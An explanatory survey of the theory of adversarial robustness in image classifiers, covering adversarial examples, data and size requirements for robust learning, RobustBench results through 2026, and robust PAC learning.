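# How theoretical computer science and cryptography entered adversarial robustness research

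## Adversarial examples and the questions theorists asked about them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most such models are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs such as photographs into classes. Security researchers first encountered the problem in spam filters and malware detectors. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Battista Biggio and colleagues, found it in neural networks. For about five years researchers studied it mostly by experiment, with some building defences and others breaking them. From 2018 on, cryptographers and complexity theorists (who study which problems computers can solve in a feasible amount of time) began to prove theorems about it. They asked how much data a robust classifier needs, whether any feasible computation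 can find such a classifier, and whether a dishonest trainer could plant a weakness that no efficient test would reveal.

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each of the photograph's input values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, then labelled the panda a gibbon. They had computed the gradient of the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and moved each value in the direction that raised the loss. The added pattern looks like noise, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that people can find no meaningful structure in it even under magnification.

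Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter in linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the total by εmn. This change grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its effects mostly cancel. The researchers argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

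An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a picture of a gibbon, so the question only makes sense with a limit on the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and it is stated in a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance. Much of the experimental work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which means that each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8.

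Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, set two kinds of error side by side. For a classifier f and a random input x with correct label y, they are

standard error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = Pr[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ]

Robust error is always at least as large as the error on unmodified inputs, since x′ may equal x. Experimenters usually report robust accuracy instead, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. These figures can overstate robustness, because the formula covers every change within the budget and an attack may miss a harmful one.

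The formula also assumes that a change within the budget does not change the correct label, which is not always true at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people in a small study and estimated that about 10% of the images no longer fit their original labels. 100% robust accuracy is therefore not a sensible target on that benchmark.

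### The arms race up to early 2018

The defence that lasted is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ to minimise E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where L is the loss, E is the average over the data and the maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget. In the inner step, an attacker looks for the change that maximises the loss on a training image. In the outer step, the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst-case images, and the two steps alternate. For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which makes small changes that raise the loss and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the budget. This method is not guaranteed to find the worst change,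 because the loss has many separate peaks. But when they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around single images, the peaks all had nearly the same height. They took this as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

Most other defences did not last. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on denying the attacker useful gradients, although the adversarial examples still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, and reduced four of them, taken alone, to 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant of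 it kept 15% at about half the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues also noted that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed, which testing cannot do.

So in early 2018 the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 47%, when ordinary models scored over 95% on unchanged images.

Those numbers are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% accuracy under attack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests all its models with the same set of attacks. That model gets 93.6% of unchanged images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a model that makes random choices as it runs, but it used a different attack protocol, so the two figures can't be used to rank the models. Bartoldson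 and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 with up to 300 million synthetic training images. The curves they fitted to their results level off near 90%, and they estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations.

### Four explanations

In May 2018 Sébastien Bubeck and Ilya Razenshteyn of Microsoft Research and Eric Price of the University of Texas at Austin asked why every known classification algorithm had this weakness. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possibilities, which they took to be mutually exclusive:

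1. No robust classifier exists.
2. One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but finding it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Each possibility implies quite different practical advice. If no robust classifier exists, defenders should stop looking for one and protect the system around the model. If the bottleneck is data, they should collect more, but that effort would be wasted if the bottleneck is computation. People who publish new defences are in effect betting on the last possibility.

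The case for the first rests on concentration of measure, the geometric fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not extremely small. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in their MIT lecture notes *Backdoors in ML Models*, apply this to strings of n bits, all equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, Talagrand's inequality implies that the fraction of strings within b bit-flips of a mistake is at least 1 − 100·e^(−b²/n). For strings of 10,000 bits and 300 flips, that is more than 98%. A classifier that is right 99% of the time is therefore wrong somewhere close to nearly every input, and the number of flips needed grows only like √n. The argument does not cover every input, and it assumes that the bits are independent, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

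Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced that assumption with a more realistic one. They assumed that images come from a generator that takes d random numbers as input, and that the generator is smooth, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. Then for any classifier in which no class covers more than half of the images, over 80% of images lie within distance 2L of an image that the classifier labels differently. A typical image has size about √d in the same units, so this distance is tiny by comparison when d is large and L is not.

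However, human vision appears to be a robust classifier, because it labels images with few mistakes and is hardly affected by changes of this size. Bubeck and colleagues concluded that for real photographs L is probably too large for the theorem to give a meaningful bound. Fawzi and colleagues had already noted that either small changes can fool people too, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with many dimensions.

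People may be less robust than the reply assumes. Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool a group of ten neural networks, then flashed them at 38 volunteers for about 63 milliseconds each. The alterations shifted the volunteers' answers too. The changes were visible, up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the right class. Also, nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so nobody has tested people with the kind of attack that breaks networks. Human vision is still decent evidence against the first explanation, but not proof.

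Adi Shamir, a cryptographer and co-inventor of RSA encryption, thought that concentration of measure explained too little. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) objected that it explains why a label changes, but not why attackers can usually choose the new one. It also fails if natural photographs of cats sit deep inside the region that a network labels "cat", far from any boundary. They instead explained adversarial examples by counting how many inputs an attacker must alter. A common type of neural network is linear in patches and produces one confidence score for each of the m classes it distinguishes. Within one patch, control over about m inputs is enough to steer all the scores at once. By adjusting the same inputs again in each successive patch, an attacker can move from one class to any other without changing the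 rest. On a network that reads handwritten digits, changing the same 11 of 784 pixels was enough to turn a digit into any other. However, the altered pixels may need values outside the range that a real image allows.

Two years later, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, studied how training shapes the boundary between classes. Natural images occupy a low-dimensional sheet within the space of all possible images. In their experiments, training first pulled the boundary close to this sheet, then formed shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image fell on the correct side. The shortest way to cross the boundary is then a small step off the sheet, in a direction that looks like noise. If they are right, adversarial examples result from the way networks learn, and a robust classifier may well exist.

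The remaining possible explanations for why robust learning is hard are limited data and limited computation. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for some simple data, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. Bubeck and colleagues argued that the obstacle is computation, and gave a task that is easy to learn but computationally infeasible for a broad class of algorithms to learn robustly.

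### What complexity theory and cryptography added

An experiment can test a defence only against attacks that somebody has thought of, whereas a theorem can cover every algorithm, including those nobody has invented. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on the data a learner needs is such a theorem, and it holds however long the learner computes. When theorists prove limits on computation, they usually restrict the claim to efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. At n = 100, an algorithm that runs in n³ steps takes a million, while one that runs in 2^n steps takes about 10^30.

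Proving that no efficient algorithm exists for a problem is notoriously difficult, and Bubeck and colleagues describe two ways around this difficulty. One, which they used, is to prove hardness only for a restricted type of algorithm. The other is a reduction, which turns any instance of a problem that specialists have long failed to solve efficiently into a robust learning task, so that a good robust classifier would reveal the solution. An efficient robust learner would then solve the old problem efficiently too, so if the old problem is hard, robust learning is also hard, at least on those tasks.

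Cryptographers have a stock of such problems, since their systems depend on them. The most basic kind is a one-way function, which is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, give this example among others: the function cubes a number x, divides by n, the product of two large primes, and keeps the remainder. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover x without the primes. The definition requires every efficient algorithm to fail on typical outputs, rather than just a few hard ones, which suits learning theory because its data are random. The lecturers quote the cryptographer Silvio Micali's remark "Either way, science wins", since an efficient learner that did what such a theorem rules out would be informative too, by breaking a cryptographic assumption.

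A related idea is computational indistinguishability. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient algorithm, given a sample from one or the other, can tell which it came from with more than a tiny advantage. In symbols, for every efficient test T,

| Pr[T(sample from A) = 1] − Pr[T(sample from B) = 1] | ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. The two distributions may differ greatly, so long as finding the difference would take too long.

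Theorists also insisted on defining the attacker precisely. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues split a threat model into what the adversary can do and what it wants. Learning theory had defined attackers this way long before anyone attacked a neural network, though its attackers tampered with the training data, not later inputs. Leslie Valiant proposed such a model in 1985, according to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), one of a continuing line of papers on corrupted data. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) gave the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of what the learner had done so far.

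If an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, no learner can guarantee an error below ε, whatever the sample size. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* calls this limit well known. To see why it holds, suppose two rules disagree on a fraction ε of inputs and the adversary controls a share η of the examples. Uncorrupted examples from the region where the rules disagree then appear with probability (1 − η)ε. If the adversary places all its examples in that region with the opposite labels, and η = (1 − η)ε, both labels are equally common there and the data cannot show which rule is correct. Solving for η gives ε/(1 + ε), or about 9% of the examples for an error of 10%.

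Modern cryptographers usually assume a weaker opponent, who may follow any strategy but has only a feasible amount of time. Mądry and colleagues had this opponent in mind when they defined an attacker who may use only gradients. They chose gradients because the complexity of many machine learning problems was still poorly understood. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan keep the cryptographers' definition and extend it to insiders, such as a company that trains a model for a client and hides a backdoor in it, a secret mechanism for changing the model's answers later.

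## How much more data robust learning needs

Schmidt and colleagues began by adversarially training a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all of the 50,000 training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it got about 87% of the test images right. The network was evidently large enough to fit the training data robustly, but its robustness generalised poorly to new images. Most work on defences had assumed that a dataset big enough for good standard accuracy is also big enough for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this assumption fails even for very simple data.

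### Two Gaussian clouds

In their main model, an example x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An unknown vector θ of length √d fixes the centres of the two classes:

x = yθ + σg

Here g is Gaussian noise with independent coordinates of variance 1. The examples form two round clouds centred on θ and −θ. Since θ has length √d, its coordinates are typically about 1 in size, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can move each coordinate by up to a tenth of its typical signal. The noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal, because σ is of order d^(1/4).

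For this model they proved three things:

- One example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. The learner sets its weights to w = yx and classifies new inputs by the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of the coordinates.
- If the learner averages y·x over n examples instead, its robust error is at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d. This holds for ℓ∞ budgets up to 1/4. For very small budgets, below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.
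- If n is below a smaller constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, however long it computes and whatever kind of classifier it produces.

A classifier that always answers +1 also has a robust error of one half, because no attack can change its answer. With too few examples, a learner can do essentially no better than this classifier, which ignores the data.

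The gap comes from comparing the classifier's margin on a new example with the most an attacker can subtract from it. The margin is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the classifier is right. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear models, the attacker can subtract at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. The classifier withstands every attack on that example exactly when the margin is larger than ε‖w‖₁.

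After n examples the average is w = θ + (σ/√n)g, the true centre plus leftover noise. The margin on a new example is about d for any n, because the noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the example and the two mostly cancel. The attacker can shift the result by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w, which adds the absolute values of the weights, so the noise in them doesn't cancel. While noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n and the total shift is about 0.8εσd/√n. This is less than the margin d when n > 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √d, the number of examples needed is of order ε²√d.

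Suppose d = 10^8, σ = 30 and ε = 0.1, and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. After one example the margin is about 10^8, give or take 9 million, so ordinary mistakes practically never happen. But the weights have an average size of 24, so the attacker's shift is 0.1 × 24 × 10^8, or 2.4 × 10^8, more than twice the margin. After 100 examples the noise in each weight has fallen from 30 to 3. The average size of the weights is then about 2.5 and the shift is about 2.5 × 10^7, a quarter of the margin, so the attacker practically always fails. A learner who knew θ exactly would face a shift of only 10^7. A robust linear classifier therefore exists for these data, but the learner needs more examples to find it than to reach ordinary accuracy.

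This calculation covers one learner. To cover all of them, Schmidt and colleagues treated θ as random and asked what can be inferred about it from the training examples. Given those examples, a new positive example follows a Gaussian centred on μ, which is n/(n + σ²) times the average of y·x, and a new negative example follows the same Gaussian centred on −μ. If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract μ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average. The theorem contains a logarithm because, for this attack to work, ε must be at least as large as the largest of μ's d coordinates, which exceeds the typical one by a factor of about √(2 ln d).

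The attacker in this proof uses one fixed perturbation per class. It works against every learner that saw the same examples, so the attacker does not need to know which classifier it faces. Experimenters had already noticed that adversarial examples made for one neural network often fool others, and the Gaussian model reproduces this effect.

However, the constants in the lower bound are weak. The bound applies only when n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 ln d), which is about 0.06 examples for the numbers above, so it rules out nothing. If σ stays at 0.3 times d^(1/4) and ε at 0.1, this limit reaches one example only when d passes roughly 5 × 10^10, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The theorem establishes that the gap can exist and that it grows with the dimension, but it can't be used to calculate how many more photographs a robust classifier needs.

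Schmidt and colleagues gave two further reasons why the theorem might not apply to real images. The noise may be smaller than in their model, or the learner may know something about θ in advance, whereas the theorem covers algorithms that have to work for most values of θ. Network architecture is one source of such knowledge. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small filters all over an image. For ordinary learning, *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that a convolutional network can learn from a fixed number of examples, while a fully connected network trained by gradient descent needs a number that grows with d.

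In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers on how data affect robustness. They found broad agreement that robust models need more training examples, and even more in higher dimensions. They also warned that most of the mathematics assumes simple artificial distributions and that most of the experiments use only images.

### Why handwritten digits were easier

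By 2018, some defences already kept about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. To explain this, Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. The class centre θ is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, and each coordinate of an example agrees with yθ with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for a standard error of 1%.

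Linear classifiers do badly here under attack. With d = 10^8 and τ = 0.02, even the perfect weights w = θ give a margin of only 2τd, or 4 million, while an attacker with ε = 0.1 can shift the total by 10 million. A robust linear classifier does exist against weaker attackers, with ε of order τ, but learning it requires on the order of √d examples, up to a log factor, much as in the Gaussian case.

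But a simple non-linear step removes the problem. Before classifying, the learner replaces each coordinate with +1 if it is zero or more and with −1 otherwise. An attacker who can move each coordinate only by less than 1 cannot push any of them across zero, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1.

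Most pixels in MNIST are close to pure black or pure white, so thresholding should work there too. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with two fixed filters, one passing on only the part of each pixel's value above ε and the other only the part above 1 − ε. This sharply reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, the filters brought an ordinarily trained network close to the best published robustness. On CIFAR-10, where colours take many intermediate values, the same filters made no significant difference. A defence that succeeds on MNIST may therefore do so because the pixels are nearly black and white, and several defences of the time had been tested mainly on MNIST.

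They also measured the effect of sample size directly, by training networks on growing subsets of three datasets and testing them against 20-step projected gradient descent. On all three, the networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 was harder to interpret, because no method known at the time exceeded 50% even against a mild attacker and it was unclear where robust accuracy would level off.

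Some of the CIFAR-10 gap had causes other than a lack of data. Under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 44.04%. In 2020 Leslie Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% on the same 50,000 images with a larger network, mainly by stopping training before the network began to overfit.

### Unlabelled photographs and generated ones

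Collecting more labelled images is expensive, but in the Gaussian model a learner needs very few labels. One labelled example already gives a classifier that is almost never wrong on unmodified inputs. The learner can use this classifier to label 99 more examples and then average all 100. In the worked example above, this cuts the attacker's shift to about 2.5 × 10^7, just as 100 human labels would.

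Yair Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved a version of this argument and tested it on photographs. They used an ordinary classifier to label about 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, then adversarially trained a network on these images and CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 59.53%, against 53.08% for the best model of that year without added images. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and their model scores 56.03%. Runtian Zhai and colleagues and Amir Najafi and colleagues separately published theory and experiments on unlabelled data for robust learning that same year.

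*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) replaced extra photographs with images from generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling those they have seen. These models were trained only on the original training set. With 100 million generated images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost nine points to 66.10%, about as good as the best results with extra real photographs at the time.

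This is odd if the shortage is one of information. A generator trained on 50,000 images contains only information from those images and from its own design. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first trains a generator. So the nine points came from making better use of the same data, and part of the apparent shortage of examples was a weakness of the training method. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* also reports that even unrealistic images drawn from a Gaussian distribution can help, which is hard to explain as added information about the objects in the photographs.

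The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. In 2023 a newer kind of generator gave 70.69% with 50 million images, half as many as in 2021. These are the main steps on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Year | Images added to the original 50,000 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | 44.04% |
| 2019 | about 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
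| 2021 | 100 million generated | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 73.71% |

The networks also grew over these years, so not all of the gain in the table comes from the added images. But the highest entry without added images, from 2024, is only 58.09%.

### The record in 2026 and what limits it

Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% was still the best well-tested result in 2026. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust model, but that figure is based on AutoAttack alone. The model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operator, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values and so disturbs the gradients that attacks rely on. When an attack computes gradients using a smooth substitute for the operator, the figure falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator. RobustBench ranks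 the original network above the MeanSparse version, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the original first.

The returns from adding more of everything are shrinking. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the top results exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the resulting loss with the formula

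L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. The first two terms vanish as the network and the dataset grow. E does not, and it depends on how closely the generated images match real ones. By their estimate, perfect images would lower E only from 0.56 to 0.48. The formula also implies that a fixed computing budget goes furthest when network and dataset grow at about the same rate, and earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their data.

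Other studies also find that more data alone helps little. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied certified robustness, which requires a mathematical proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given image. For one family of networks, each doubling of the dataset helped less than the last unless the network grew too. But randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, kept improving. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, while ten times more weights reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far larger, less selective collections.

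Part of the remaining error comes from attacked images that no longer fit their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted 727 such images among the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. In 39% of the 727, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, which fooled most of the human viewers in the same way as the network. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%. The count is rough because the viewers were three members of the research team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge. Average human accuracy on the full set, measured the same way, was about 90%, but the comparison favors people in one respect because the attacks targeted the network rather than people.

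That leaves a gap of about 17 points between the network and people on the valid images. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as, for example, a cat with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. By the same measure, real photographs of one class vary in about 10. A set that spreads in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the images varied in fewer directions, but even the most robust networks still classified vastly more images as cats than people would.

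The correlation between high dimension and lack of robustness does not show which causes the other. If small changes to an image can easily push a network towards "cat", a short search will turn nearly any noise image into one the network confidently labels a cat. The images found this way will keep the spread of the noise they started from, so their high dimension may be another way of measuring the network's lack of robustness.

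### How large a smooth classifier must be

A robust classifier may also need more weights than an ordinary one. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that a model needs about nd weights to smoothly fit n noisy data points in d dimensions. About n weights are enough if the fit doesn't have to be smooth.

They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Suppose that the labels contain random noise of variance v, and that the model's average squared error on the training points is v − κ, so that it has fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability,

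Lip(f) ≥ c · κ · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, when inputs are scaled to have length about 1. With p = n the constant has to be at least of order √d, and it can be of order 1 only when p is near nd.

The proof uses concentration of measure. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over most of the data, with fluctuations of about L/√d, so it is unlikely to fit random noise in the labels. The probability that a given function does so on all n points is about exp(−κ²nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about κ²nd/L², which rearranges to the formula. The argument assumes that the data concentrate in this way, or come from a mixture of a moderate number of distributions that do, and that the weights are not extremely large.

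For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million, compared with tens of millions of weights in the wide networks that researchers trained adversarially in 2018. But photographs do not fill all 3,072 dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke suggested replacing d with an effective dimension. Salvatore and colleagues estimate a value of about 20 for natural images of one class, which reduces nd to a million. The range from one million to 150 million is too wide to determine whether a particular network is big enough. Still, the prediction that robustness requires larger networks agrees with earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which small networks could fail to learn anything useful from adversarial training while larger ones succeeded.

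The law gives a necessary but not a sufficient condition. Ordinary networks with hundreds of millions of weights still fail completely under attack, because ordinary training does not favour the smooth solution. Nor does a large Lipschitz constant imply a high robust error, since the function may be steep only far from any real image. The law also applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study were trained on most of their generated images just once, so they had little chance to memorise them. For the largest dataset in the study, nd is about 3 × 10^11, a thousand times the number of weights in the biggest network, but the law does not rule out a robust network of that size.

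## Which classes of classifier can be learned robustly

Schmidt and colleagues proved their √d gap for one particular kind of data distribution. A learner rarely knows the distribution of its data, so theorists more often ask how many examples are enough whatever the distribution. They usually work within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A proof in 2026 established that robust learning in this framework needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning, but the result depends on which of two common definitions of robust error one uses.

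### PAC learning and VC dimension

A PAC learner starts with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of one design. It receives m random labelled examples and outputs a classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error must be at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class. The required m may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the distribution the examples come from. Theorists call the problem realizable if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and agnostic if they do not assume this.

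The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the richness of a class of classifiers. A class shatters a set of points if its classifiers can produce every two-way labelling of them, and the VC dimension v is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the classifiers that answer +1 above some threshold on the number line and −1 below it have v = 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the lower of two points +1 and the higher one −1. Classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line have v = 3.

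A class with VC dimension v can label m points in at most about (em/v)^v ways. For lines in the plane and 100 points, this is under a million, out of about 10^30 possible labellings. A classifier with error above ε labels m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and when so few classifiers are effectively different, probably none of the bad ones will label every example correctly. The learner can therefore pick any classifier in the class with the fewest training mistakes, a method called empirical risk minimisation. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) restates the classical result that, up to logarithmic factors, (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice in the realizable case and (v + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. If v is infinite, no learner succeeds.

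Empirical risk minimisation is a proper method, meaning that it outputs a classifier from the class being learned. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a vote among several classifiers. In ordinary learning, this freedom reduces the data needed by at most a logarithmic factor.

### A simple class that defeats every proper learner

Theorists make the problem robust by replacing ordinary error with robust error. They allow the attacker any fixed set of permitted changes to each input, including large changes. The natural method is then robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training data. Adversarial training is a practical approximation to this method.

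Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this method can fail even when v = 1, however many examples the learner gets. They took 3m points so far apart that no input lies within the attacker's reach of two of them. Every classifier in the class labels all 3m points +1, but near each of m points it has one weak spot, an input within the attacker's reach that it labels −1. The class has one classifier for every choice of m points, and no two classifiers share a weak spot.

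This class has VC dimension 1. To shatter two inputs, it would need two classifiers that label the first input −1 and disagree on the second, but at most one classifier labels any given input −1.

Now suppose the data come from only 2m of the points, all labelled +1. One classifier in the class is perfectly robust on these data, because its weak spots all lie near the m unused points. The learner sees m examples and has to guess which of the remaining points are in use. With m = 100, 200 of the 300 points are in use, and the learner has seen at most 100 of them. A proper learner must output a classifier with 100 weak spots. If it puts them all near the 200 unseen points, its robust training error is zero, but about 50 of the weak spots will fall near points in use, which gives a robust error of 50/200, or 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into a single class,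 still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

An improper learner can easily learn the class built for a single m. It can output the majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class. At most one of them is wrong on any input, so the majority is always right.

### What the first improper learner cost

Montasser and colleagues used voting to show that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly, whatever the attacker may do to an input.

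1. It runs robust empirical risk minimisation on every small subset of the training data, with a number of examples proportional to v, and collects the resulting classifiers in a pool.
2. It adds every permitted perturbation of every training example to the data. There may be infinitely many, but if all classifiers in the pool treat two perturbations alike, it needs to keep only one of them.
3. It applies boosting, a method that repeatedly picks a classifier from the pool and then gives more weight to the inputs which that classifier gets wrong. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right on every perturbed input.
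4. It keeps a small random selection of these classifiers, whose majority is still right everywhere on the perturbed training data.

The final vote depends only on the k of the m training examples that were used to train the selected classifiers, so the other m − k examples serve as a test set. There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, so the vote is unlikely to have passed this test by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at most (k ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − k).

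The drawback is that k is of order v·v\*, where v\* is the dual VC dimension. This is the VC dimension with the roles of classifiers and inputs swapped, or the largest number of classifiers that the inputs can split in every possible way. For linear classifiers v\* is about as large as v, but in the worst case it is nearly 2^(v+1). A class with v = 10 could have v\* = 2,047, and the bound would then require thousands of times more data than ordinary learning. The learner also makes on the order of m^v calls to robust empirical risk minimisation, which is about 10^30 calls for m = 1,000 examples and v = 10.

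### An optimal learner, and why voting needs so little data

The upper bound was too high for some classes, and for others it was infinite even though a finite number of examples was enough. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier, so that v is infinite, and the attacker can replace any input with any other. Then only a classifier that gives the same answer for every input can be robust, and the learner can work out which answer to give from a single example.

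*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) defined a dimension that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable, and that gives the number of examples needed up to logarithmic factors. The dimension comes from a graph whose nodes are all the datasets of n examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly under every allowed attack. An edge joins two datasets that differ in one example if those two examples have opposite labels and the attacker can turn both into the same input z. Any answer the learner gives on z is wrong for one of the two datasets, so a learner amounts to a choice of direction for every edge. The best choice gives a learner whose error with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times that of any other learner with n examples.

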